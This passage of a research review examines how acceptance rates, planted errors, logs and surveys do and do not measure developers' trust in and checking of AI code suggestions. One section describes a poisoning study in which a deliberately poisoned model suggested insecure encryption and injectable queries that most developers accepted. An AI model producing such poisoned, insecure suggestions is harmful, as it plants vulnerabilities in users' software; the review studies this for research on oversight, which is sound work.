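*Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, describes over-reliance as accepting AI output "without sufficient validation" and under-reliance as rejecting output because it is complex or poorly explained, even when the code is correct. A researcher who could reliably identify correct code could count the correct suggestions that a developer rejected, which would at least give an upper limit for under-reliance. By this definition, though, over-reliance depends on whether the developer checked the code sufficiently before relying on it. A developer who accepts a correct suggestion without reading it has over-relied on the tool, and testing the code later won't reveal that.

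Developers often reject suggestions that a tool's model rates as likely to be accepted. Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, studied Google's internal completion tool, whose model estimates how likely the developer is to accept each suggestion. Developers accepted only 50% of suggestions when the model was extremely confident. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence of personal preferences, but the model could also be overconfident.

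### Is acceptance a measure of trust?

The Google study is the clearest case for treating acceptance as trust. Brown and colleagues use a definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. They argue that developers who accept a suggestion make themselves vulnerable to AI-written code in the belief that it will help them. They also cite earlier studies that measured trust by how often people adopted a model's answer as their own. The idea is widespread. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 88 papers, gives a developer accepting or rejecting a generated snippet as its example of a typical trust relation.

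If trust means willingness to be vulnerable, accepting a suggestion shows trust most clearly when the developer then moves on. A developer who presses Tab in order to test the code, and can undo the change with one keystroke, has risked very little.

Brown and colleagues interviewed 12 developers at Google about what made them trust AI tools. The developers' answers concerned the suggestion, their own experience and the work at hand. The researchers then looked for signs of each in the logs, using a sample of one million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers. They kept only suggestions connected with a code change that the developer eventually made, which leaves out abandoned work. They used a regression model to estimate how each factor was related to the odds of acceptance, allowing for the fact that some developers accept more suggestions than others.

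Google gives developers a "readability" certificate for a programming language after a long review of their style in it. Developers with the certificate had 30.5% higher odds of accepting a suggestion in that language. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so if a developer without the certificate accepts 25% of suggestions, an otherwise similar developer with it would accept about 30%. The odds were 23.1% higher when the model's own score was one standard deviation higher, and 20.8% lower in test files. Medium-length suggestions had higher odds of acceptance than short or long ones, and the official priority of the work made no significant difference.

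Experts' higher acceptance rate could reflect more trust in the tool, better suggestions or better checking. Experts may get better suggestions because the model learned from code that follows Google's style rules, and certified developers write in that style, so q could be higher for them. They may also check more accurately. Suppose a novice accepts 60% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, while an expert accepts 90% and 10%. If 60% of suggestions are right (q = 0.6), the novice accepts 44% of all suggestions and the expert accepts 58%. The expert accepts more because they recognise good code more reliably, and 7% of what they accept is wrong, compared with 18% for the novice.

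The interviews give some support to this second explanation. One developer said they had very little trust in a C++ suggestion because they couldn't tell whether it was good. That person's trust depended on being able to check, so trust and checking are not clear alternatives. A developer may well trust a tool because they know they can catch its mistakes.

For test files, Brown and colleagues offer explanations that have little to do with trust. A developer writing a test may already have a narrow behaviour in mind, which makes a multi-line suggestion less useful, or the model may ignore the project's local conventions. Either of these would lower h or q.

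In the Google study, job level had no significant effect on acceptance. Developers who had been at Google for less than six months had 7.3% higher odds of accepting than those with one to three years there, but a new employee can have a long career behind them. Developers who had recently written a lot of code in the language also accepted more, which doesn't fit the idea that inexperience drives acceptance. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) overstates these results by citing the study as showing that early-career developers accept more than senior ones. The paper suggests that newer developers may have more trust.

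Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may accept a suggestion and delete it at once, that they did not follow the code any further, and that their results are correlations. They also want trust to be "appropriate", with developers still reviewing what they accept. Two months later, an article by Storer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the study, largely omitted these caveats. It reported that Google developers who often accepted suggestions submitted more code changes and spent less time looking for information than those who accepted few, and concluded that "developers who trust gen AI more are more productive".

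A developer can accept more suggestions and finish more work without trusting the tool more. Suppose two careful developers each accept 90% of correct suggestions (h = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). The model suits one developer's work better, so 80% of that developer's suggestions are correct (q = 0.8), compared with 40% of the other's (q = 0.4). They accept 74% and 42% of suggestions, respectively. The first developer gets twice as much correct code from the tool and could easily finish more work as a result. Storer and colleagues controlled for job level, tenure, programming language and type of development, which would remove some differences of this kind, but they don't mention controlling for the quality of the suggestions.

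Their own survey figures also show people using tools they don't much trust. Outside Google, 75% of respondents said generative AI had improved their productivity, while 39% trusted the quality of its output "a little" or "not at all". If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 14% said AI had made them more productive but had little or no trust in its output.

Shah and colleagues don't use acceptance to measure trust, because acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. They also note that students in an earlier study preferred to get code from Copilot's chat, where it's harder to say what counts as accepting. So they gave a questionnaire to 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, before a lecture on Copilot, after it, and again after a ten-day project in a large code base. Average trust rose over the study, yet after the project students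 stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to verify or correct its output. Trust in a tool and a belief in checking it can evidently grow together, so a researcher who measured trust still wouldn't know how much checking went on.

Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025), in *What Needs Attention?*, also treat trust as distinct from reliance and not directly observable. They measured it by asking 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft four questions. Developers who reported more trust had stronger intentions to use the tools. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) cites three earlier experiments in which behavioural measures of trust did not match the trust people reported.

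The objection is sound. In the formula, a change in attitude can affect a only through h and f, while a change in q affects a even if attitudes stay the same. But a questionnaire can't supply the missing quantities either. The careful team and the indifferent team could give identical answers about how much they trust the tool, even though 40% of the suggestions one of them accepts are wrong.

Baltes and colleagues searched the abstracts of 2,670 recent papers from leading software engineering venues and found 58 that mentioned trust. Only three of the 58 defined it, and one referred to an established model. They object to equating acceptance with trust, since time pressure, the task and the possible consequences also influence what people accept. But, following Schmidt and colleagues, they allow that acceptance may be a reasonable proxy for trust when researchers compare treatments, such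 as different ways of presenting suggestions, or compare groups under the same treatment.

For treatments, the formula supports part of this. If researchers assign developers at random to two versions of an editor with the same model behind them, q should be about the same in both groups. The difference in acceptance is then

a₁ − a₂ = q·(h₁ − h₂) + (1 − q)·(f₁ − f₂)

so it must come from how people respond. It still doesn't show whether they became more trusting or more discerning. Suppose that with a plain display, developers accept 70% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, which at q = 0.6 gives a rate of 54%. One new display highlights doubtful code and moves h and f to 0.9 and 0.1. Another adds a reassuring label and moves them to 0.74 and 0.34. Both raise the rate to 58%. With the highlighting, the wrong share of accepted suggestions falls from 22% to 7%, and with the label it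 rises to 23%. A display could also improve people's checking without any effect on the rate: h = 0.8 and f = 0.15 gives 54% again, with half as many wrong suggestions accepted.

Comparisons between groups are weaker when developers see different suggestions, as they do in daily work, because the tool builds each suggestion from the code the developer is already writing. Google's certified and uncertified developers used the same tool, but they probably worked on different code and got suggestions of different quality. The regression adjusts for the model's score, which helps, but that score predicts whether a developer will accept the code rather than whether the code is right.

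## What happens when researchers know which suggestions are wrong?

Researchers can estimate f, the chance that a developer accepts a wrong suggestion, by making some suggestions wrong on purpose. They mix these planted errors into the tool's normal output and count how many people accept:

f ≈ planted errors accepted ÷ planted errors shown

If the careful team and the indifferent team each saw 50 planted errors typical of the tool's mistakes, the careful team would accept about 5 and the indifferent team about 29, even though their overall acceptance rates are the same.

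### Clover's attention checks

Hutchison and colleagues planted errors, which they call attention checks, in the suggestions of a coding tool named Clover. Clover used the language model Gemini 3 to suggest one line of code at a time, and occasionally showed a line that conflicted with a student's immediate goal, such as `count--` where a counter needed `count++`. The researchers call these lines inconsistent rather than incorrect because a student could still turn them into working code later. The 55 students were taking a first-year Java course, the second in their university's introductory programming sequence. After a warm-up problem, they had an hour for the "rainfall problem", a common exercise in research on programming education.

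A student fails a check by accepting the line, either with Tab or by typing it out, without changing it straight away. Any other response, including ignoring the line, counts as a pass. Two rates follow:

failed-check rate = failed checks ÷ checks shown

Tab-acceptance rate = lines accepted with Tab and not changed at once ÷ all lines shown, including checks

Under these rules, a student who accepts `count--`, runs the program, sees a wrong total and fixes the line fails the check, even though they found the error. This may have happened fairly often. Students who ran their code more spent less time on each suggestion and tended to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and then ran the program to verify the logic.

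The researchers compared students with Spearman's correlation, which uses each student's rank instead of the raw values:

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab-acceptance rate and failed-check rate | 0.73 |
| Average dwell time and failed-check rate | −0.26 |
| Number of runs and tests passed | 0.26 |
| Failed-check rate and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Average dwell time and tests passed | −0.17 |
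| Tab-acceptance rate and tests passed | −0.10 |

With 55 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the first of these does. The links to task performance may be weak partly because of the task. Twenty-two students passed all 26 tests, and the class average was 10.4. Those 22 students alone account for that average (22 × 26 ÷ 55 = 10.4), so the other 33 must have passed almost no tests. When scores are this close to all or nothing, one compiler error could hide any benefit of careful reading.

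### How much of the 0.73 is built in?

Students can fail a check only by accepting it. A student who accepts everything therefore fails every check, and one who accepts nothing passes them all, whether or not either of them reads the code. Suppose four students each see 50 right lines and 10 checks:

| Student | Right lines accepted | Checks accepted | Acceptance rate | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
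| A | 10 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 |
| B | 25 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| D | 45 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 77% | 0.8 |

Among A, B and C, the acceptance rate and the failed-check rate have a correlation of 1, even though all three ignore correctness equally and differ only in how readily they press Tab. Leaving the checks out of the acceptance rate would remove some double counting, but the three acceptance rates would still be 20%, 50% and 90%. D accepts far more suggestions than B but fails far fewer checks.

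The remedy is to compare how often each student accepts wrong lines with how often the same student accepts right ones. Clover's data don't allow this, because nobody marked the ordinary suggestions as right or wrong. Experienced programmers could grade them afterwards, or the tool could show some lines that researchers already know are right. To find out whether students who accept more suggestions are less discerning, the researchers should also calculate the acceptance rate from one set of suggestions and h − f (the acceptance rate for right lines minus the rate for wrong ones) from another. Otherwise the same key presses would count towards both of the measures being correlated.

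The observed correlation is below 1, so something besides willingness to press Tab affected the results. That could be real differences in attention or just chance, since a failed-check rate based on a few checks is very noisy. The paper doesn't report how many checks each student saw.

### Comparing right and wrong suggestions

Kaufman and Murali (2026) made this comparison with 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. For each of 26 short Python functions, the researchers chose one right and one wrong assertion from those GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so they knew which were wrong without having to plant the errors themselves.

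Each programmer judged up to ten assertions. They correctly identified 73.9% of the right assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. If calling an assertion right counts as accepting it, h is 0.74, f is 0.51 and d′ is about 0.6, compared with a d′ of 2.56 for the careful team. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they had judged correctly, and their experience did not predict their accuracy. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed.

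These programmers knew that their job was to judge the code, which probably made them more alert than someone with a deadline. But developers at work can run code in their own project, so the figures don't directly measure everyday acceptance.

The results for single functions show why researchers need to include the right versions of the assertions. For a function called `common`, 92% of programmers called the right assertion right, but only 10% recognised the wrong one. For `match_parens`, only 18% called the right assertion right, and 82% recognised the wrong one. Programmers barely distinguished right from wrong in either case, because they mostly approved of both assertions for `common` and mostly rejected both for `match_parens`. A researcher who had shown only the wrong assertions would have concluded that the error in `match_parens` was much easier to see. These two functions had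 the largest gaps of the 26, and each percentage is based on only about 14 answers.

Correct suggestions also mattered in an experiment by Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), reported in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*. Fifty undergraduates solved 14 Python problems with advice from a chatbot. The researchers had written the chatbot's first answers in advance. Eight were accurate, and six had errors such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Overreliance was the share of flawed advice that a student followed (f in this report), and underreliance was the share of accurate advice that a student rejected (1 − h).

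Students who rated their programming knowledge higher rejected less of the accurate advice (a correlation of −0.44), but self-rated knowledge had no significant correlation with following the flawed advice. An experiment that tested only planted errors would therefore have found no clear benefit of knowledge.

Trust in AI before the task didn't predict overreliance either, but trust in the chatbot afterwards correlated with it (0.44). Pitts and colleagues suggest a possible "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted answer increases trust, and that trust makes students more likely to accept the next error. A simpler explanation is that students who didn't notice the errors had no reason to lower their trust in the chatbot.

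*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct or incorrect code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they demand more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. Both results may be true, since they concern different tasks.

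### Professionals and insecure code

The best-known experiment with professionals is an older one on security, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023). It studied "poisoning", an attack in which someone slips insecure examples into a model's training data so that it later suggests insecure code. The researchers poisoned a model of their own and put it into a VS Code extension. Thirty developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience, each did three Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, querying a database and looking up an internet address. Ten had a chat-style tool that wrote code from a description in English, ten had a completion tool, and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in cybersecurity.

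The planted suggestions worked but were insecure. The researchers counted how many developers handed in code with the planted flaw, and how many in the group without a tool made the same mistake unaided:

| Flaw | Planted code used, chat-style tool | Planted code used, completion tool | Same flaw, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
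| Database query open to attack | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to attack | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The encryption mode gives the clearest evidence that the chat-style tool misled developers, but with groups this small, the true rate behind "8 of 10" could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The database task shows almost no influence from the tool, because nine out of ten developers wrote a vulnerable query without help. Developers who accept a flaw they would have written anyway may not know enough to see it, however closely they read.

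In research on AI advice in other fields, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates influence from agreement by counting acceptance only when a person's first decision differed from the AI's. In programming, this would mean asking developers for their own solution, or at least a sketch of it, before they see the suggestion.

The lower percentages for the completion tool don't show that its users checked more carefully. Most of them began by searching the web, and when they pasted in a finished example, the tool had nothing left to complete and showed no planted suggestion. The percentages are shares of developers, not of suggestions shown, so some people who never saw an error were counted as having resisted it.

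Oh and colleagues also watched the developers work and interviewed them afterwards, and their notes show only a loose connection between accepting code and checking it. Four users of the chat-style tool weren't confident that they understood their code, but they did run it to see whether it met the task's requirements. It did, because the flaws affected security and not the program's normal output. One security expert tried to replace the fixed key with a random one, ran into errors and went back to the planted version because time was short. Another rejected two planted suggestions because he doubted that the tool's code would work, not because he was thinking about security in particular. Judged by the number of errors they accepted, the first expert looks careless about the key and the second looks careful about the other two flaws.

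An error can survive because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction required extra work.

When researchers know which suggestions are wrong, they can observe what programmers do after accepting one. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), programmers received predetermined suggestions, some of them faulty. One group used an editor that displays a program's values as the code runs, and the other worked without that display. In one task, three participants, all without the live display, accepted a mostly correct suggestion that contained a bug. One of them never ran the code. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

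Oh and colleagues used a far weaker model than today's, and their chat-style tool is closer to an early chatbot than to a coding agent. But the problem persists with newer tools. In the user study in *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 17 of 21 participants, most of them graduate students with security training, missed every planted vulnerability.

### How realistic can a planted error be?

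An estimate of f from planted errors applies to errors of the same kind. Anyone who reads the line and knows what the counter is for can see that `count--` should be `count++`, so missing that error is fairly good evidence of inattention. A weak encryption mode can get past an attentive reader who isn't a cryptographer. Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't fully replicate a model's spontaneous mistakes, and that they didn't account for the type or complexity of the suggestions. Kaufman and Murali used a model's real mistakes, which are closer to those in daily work, but they still had to select them, leaving out assertions that were trivial or very long, for example.

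The number of errors also matters. In the student experiment, 6 of the 14 answers (43%) were flawed. People who notice so many errors may start to distrust the tool's good suggestions too, which would lower both h and f. Fewer errors make the tool seem more normal but leave the estimate for each person very uncertain. If a developer accepts 2 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from 3% to 56%. Researchers can pool data from many developers to estimate a group's average, but they can't tell from that average which developers were checking.

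### Consent and real projects

Researchers who plant errors usually deceive participants, since people who expect errors will look for them. The students in the Clover study consented and could earn the same extra credit without taking part, but nobody told them in advance that some suggestions would be deliberately wrong. Temple University's ethics board approved this. Oh and colleagues also had approval from their university's board. They told participants that they could withdraw at any time but concealed the poisoning and the study's purpose. Some of the security experts still guessed that the tasks were about security.

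Researchers who deceive participants normally debrief them afterwards, explaining what they hid and why. Oh and colleagues asked developers in an exit interview whether they had noticed the vulnerabilities and knew about poisoning attacks. Neither their paper nor the one on Clover describes a formal debriefing. Debriefing also has a practical use in these studies, because a developer who leaves with a flawed encryption routine that seemed to work may use it again.

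Oh and colleagues also had to protect people outside the study, because they had published their extension in Microsoft's public marketplace. They put a warning in its description and ran the model's server only during the study.

The risks grow if a company plants errors in everyday work. The average Copilot user in GitHub's 2022 survey saw 1,872 suggestions in four weeks. If 1% of those had been planted errors, each user would have seen about 19. A developer who accepted 20% of them would have put nearly four deliberate errors into real code, and a thousand such developers would have put in about 3,700. The estimate of each developer's f, the share of wrong suggestions they accept, would still have a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

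A few seconds after the developer accepts a wrong line, the tool could replace it with the right one. This would protect the project but measure only whether the developer accepts the suggestion. If the fault stays until the commit, the developer has time to find it, but may also build on it, copy it elsewhere or lose an afternoon because of it.

Coding agents raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their changes can span many files. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing AI reviewers by putting known defects into realistic pull requests, since nobody knows all the defects in real ones. The same test would work on human reviewers in a copy of the repository, where the defects could not reach users. But reviewers who know that the code will never run may review it differently from code in their own project.

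## What checking do the logs miss?

Planted errors can show how often developers let wrong code through, but not what they did beforehand. To find out, researchers have to watch developers program or ask them what they did, and compare the findings with the tool's logs.

### Between two key presses

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed comparison, studied 21 engineers, researchers and interns at a large organisation. They used the August 2022 version of Copilot, an early tool that showed suggestions as dimmed text at the cursor. Each did one short programming task, nearly always in Python, which took about 12 minutes on average. Eleven had never used Copilot before.

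Copilot's log of such a session records when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted, rejected or browsed one. Mozannar and colleagues cut each screen recording into segments at these moments. Right after the task, the programmers watched the segments and assigned each segment one of 12 labels, such as "writing new functionality" or "thinking/verifying suggestion". They assigned 3,137 labels in all, about 149 per person.

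Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, compared with 14% for writing new code. The true share could be higher, because running and debugging code had a separate label, and the instructions were to label a piece of the session as typing if the programmer checked a suggestion and then typed something. But the verifying label also covers merely thinking about a suggestion, which may not amount to checking it.

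Much of this work came after the programmer had pressed Tab. The programmers marked 61 pieces as "deferring thought for later", meaning they accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so afterwards. If each label stands for one acceptance, that is about one acceptance in six. Some wanted to see the code with syntax colouring, which the dimmed suggestion lacked. Others were waiting for the rest of the code, because Copilot often suggested a block one line at a time. In the paper's example, one line calls a function, `cost()`, that Copilot writes only several suggestions later, so the programmer could not properly judge the line when it appeared.

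After 53.2% of these deferrals, the programmer verified the suggestion immediately. In the other cases they may have come back to it later or not at all. The average verification time for deferred suggestions was 3.25 seconds counting only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds counting the checking afterwards as well. A few long checks pull up the second average, but the median also rose, from 2 seconds to 6.5. Even when programmers had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they looked at it again afterwards 19% of the time. Dwell time stops at the first key press, so it includes none of the checking after acceptance.

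Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred checking, but only 18% of those they had verified first. They may therefore have found much to fix when they checked later, though they may also have been more likely to defer checking suggestions that looked unfinished.

Copilot recorded a rejection whenever the programmer typed something different, whether or not they had considered the suggestion. Of the 1,024 suggestions shown, 234 appeared while the programmer was writing a prompt. Programmers accepted 10.7% of these and, according to Mozannar and colleagues, consistently ignored the rest. Excluding all 234 would raise the acceptance rate from 34% to about 41%, with no change in how programmers judged the suggestions they did consider.

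Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes. This would exclude code that failed a later check, but we still couldn't tell whether the remaining code had passed such a check or nobody had looked at it again.

### Which checks leave a trace?

People check code in many ways that an editor can't record. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed answers to a 2025 survey of scientists who program, nearly all in the United States. Each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The table gives the share of the 506 usable accounts that mentioned each check, and the most that a log could be expected to show of it.

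| Check | Accounts mentioning it | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | A run, and whether it ended in an error |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | The run, but not the inspection |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | None, except that time passes |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% | The run that drew it |
| Using knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% | None |
| Looking up documentation or published work | 8.9% | A page visit, outside the coding tool |
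| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | The run, but perhaps not the comparison |
| Running automated tests | 2.8% | A test run and its result |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% | A later prompt |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% | None, unless it happens in a code review |
| Doing the mathematics by hand | 1.2% | None |

The percentages are minimum figures, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote down. A respondent who mentioned looking at a plot must have run the code to get it, but they didn't count that as running the code. Whether a check leaves a trace also depends on which log is examined. Most of these scientists used ChatGPT, and its server doesn't record what someone later runs in R or Python on their own computer.

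Running code is both the most common check and one of the easiest to record, but how much a run checks depends on how closely someone looks at the result. One respondent made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the generated code on them. Others only wanted to know whether the code ran without errors. The log could contain a successful run in either case.

Undoing a change and sending a follow-up prompt are better evidence of checking, because they concern particular code. A developer who tells the chatbot that its function fails on an empty list has evidently found a fault. But developers mostly leave these traces when a check finds something wrong. A developer who reads a correct function, works through two cases in their head and moves on has checked it thoroughly but has nothing to undo or complain about. If researchers count only checks that leave traces,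 people who get good suggestions will seem to check less.

### Why a test run proves little

Suppose a developer accepts eight suggestions in ten minutes and then runs the project's tests, which all pass. This doesn't show that all eight were checked. The tests may execute the code from only three of them, and the developer may have run the tests because of a line they typed by hand. In Oh and colleagues' experiment with poisoned suggestions, running the program didn't reveal the planted flaws, because the insecure code did what the task required.

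The timing of a test run is not enough to show that the developer was checking a suggestion. If a developer runs the tests every five minutes out of habit, a test run will follow within two minutes of about 40% of acceptances by chance alone (2 ÷ 5). To use test runs as evidence, a researcher has to compare how soon they follow acceptances with how soon they follow other events, such as rejections or stretches of typing. Even a clear difference would show only that acceptances in general prompt testing. Connecting a run with one suggestion requires more specific evidence, such as a new test that calls the accepted function or a debugger stopping on the accepted line.

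A coding agent can write a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again before the developer looks at anything. Unless the log separates the agent's commands from the developer's, it can record many test runs even when no person has checked the code.

### What developers say about their reading

Logs barely capture reading, so researchers have to ask developers about it or look for it in recordings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did both in a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the generations in Cursor, their main tool. That figure comes from Cursor's own analytics and covers 13 of the 16 developers.

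In METR's survey, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. All of them said they needed to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. The researchers also labelled developers' activity in 44 usable screen recordings of tasks with AI allowed, and found that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That would be about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, the average length in the trial.

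Eleven minutes could be enough to read every line if the AI had written only a small part of the change. The recordings may also miss some reading, because labellers can see a developer scroll or select text but can't easily tell someone studying a motionless screen from someone who has stopped working. The 9% and the 75% are therefore compatible, but the recordings don't confirm that developers read every line.

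The 9% is also much lower than the 22.4% that Mozannar and colleagues found, but the studies used different tasks and labelling methods, so the gap doesn't show that developers had started checking less. Mozannar's Copilot users did short exercises and labelled their own recordings, whereas METR's developers did real work and other people labelled their screen recordings.

Some of the most time-consuming checking in METR's trial ended in rejection. Developers often reviewed, tested and modified code before giving up on it, and one spent at least an hour on attempts with AI, then reverted them all. In an acceptance rate, that hour counts no more than dismissing an unwanted line with Escape.

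What people report probably depends heavily on how the question is asked. In METR's survey, 75% of developers said they read every line, but only 19% of the scientists' accounts mentioned reading the code. The developers were reporting a habit, while the scientists were describing a single task in their own words and may not have thought reading worth mentioning. Their work also differed, since METR's developers contributed to mature projects with strict standards and many of the scientists were reshaping data or adjusting a plot.

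### "Trust but verify"

Developers' accounts of their checking can also differ from their own record of what they did. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, gave 76 people a 25-minute task in Python or Java. Of these, 62 had AI tools and 14 did not. Most of the volunteers came from university software engineering courses. Afterwards, each participant divided their screen recording into intervals and labelled each one with their intention, action, tool and emotion.

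Compared with the group without AI, the AI users spent almost 10 percentage points more of their intervals running code and almost 15 points less on "reading and comprehension". They also set out to evaluate suggestions more often, by about 7 points. Wu and colleagues saw that people doing the Python task often pasted in AI-generated code, ran it without trying to understand it, and moved on if it seemed to work. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the group without AI consisted of people who had rarely or never programmed with it.

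The researchers then used an algorithm to find sequences of labels that recurred among at least 10% of the AI users. They call one of these "trust but verify":

understand the context → implement code → design or plan new code

No step in this sequence is verification, although participants could choose the labels "to verify existing code" and "to evaluate suggestions". The sequence's name makes sense only alongside the interviews with 14 participants. One said they always double-check what ChatGPT gives them, and had searched Google to confirm a link that turned out to be correct. Another said they try out Copilot's code and keep it if it works. The interviews are decent evidence that some people check AI output even when they expect it to be right, but they don't show that the mined sequence records that checking. A researcher who found the same sequence in another log shouldn't count it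 as checking.

Trying the code out wasn't always enough. Of the 62 AI users, 32 finished every part of their task, but only 10 of them had every part right. Wu and colleagues designed the tasks so that the output would help people see at once whether their code was correct. Some participants may have known about their mistakes and run out of time to fix them, but others probably assumed a result was right because it looked right.

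Asking people how sure they are doesn't tell us much about their checking. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between scientists' confidence in their evaluation of the AI's output and the checks they reported, or the number of different checks. That confidence did rise with confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). Perhaps some people trust the tool and so feel they checked enough. The short written answers may also have left out too many checks for a link to appear.

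Self-reports are the only source for some facts. One scientist admitted that the longer they work on a piece of code, the less of it they read and the more they just run it to see what happens. A log of accepted suggestions would not record that change or the reason for it. But people reporting on their own work may forget routine checks or describe themselves as more careful than they were.

Surveys and logs can also seem to conflict because they measure different people's work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, contrasts a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, with telemetry from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Most developers surveyed felt that AI had made them more productive, while the telemetry showed pull request review times rising steeply. Both can be right if developers finish their own part sooner and leave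 more for reviewers to do. Review times can include waiting, so the increase doesn't prove that reviewers read more carefully.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

An agent such as Claude Code can ask permission before each action, or the user can let it proceed without asking. Automatic approval removes one kind of checking from the log, but the user can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines automatic approval and interruptions in records of Claude Code use. Its data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

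Blockchain News reports that new users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed.

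That interpretation is reasonable, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from the change of setting itself. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, whereas a user with automatic approval has to interrupt it. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic, however experienced they are, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If 20% of sessions use automatic approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%, or 5%. If 40% do, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%, or 9%. These invented rates reproduce both published figures, even though nobody has become more or less watchful within either mode. Testing whether experience itself matters would require comparing new and experienced users within each mode.

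The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent or used it only occasionally would not be in that group.

An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, which an automatic approval doesn't. It doesn't show that they had read the code, because they may have noticed the agent opening the wrong file, remembered a requirement or grown tired of waiting. Counting interruptions also misses the checking done by a user who lets the agent finish and then spends half an hour reading the diff.

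Manual approval isn't necessarily better evidence of checking. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and argues that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it is promoting the alternative. The figure also doesn't establish it, since a user who judged every request perfectly would approve the same share if 97% of the requested actions were harmless.

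The announcement also changes what later logs can show. When users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, using it was a choice, and a rising share could reflect growing trust. Auto mode is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans, so a user can work without approving each action just because they never opened the settings.

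## What do developers change after they accept a suggestion?

Some checks are visible in the data because the developer changes or deletes the code. Persistence figures, such as those from GitHub's 2022 survey, measure how much of the text changed but not the kind of change. Newer datasets keep the code itself, in some cases up to the commit, so researchers can look at the edits.

### Kept almost whole, or deleted

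*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) presents DECODE, a dataset of 53,614 before-and-after pairs of code from 1,141 developers who used a VS Code extension and had agreed to share their code. The extension offered completions from 20 language models, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025, and saved the open file whenever the developer paused for a second.

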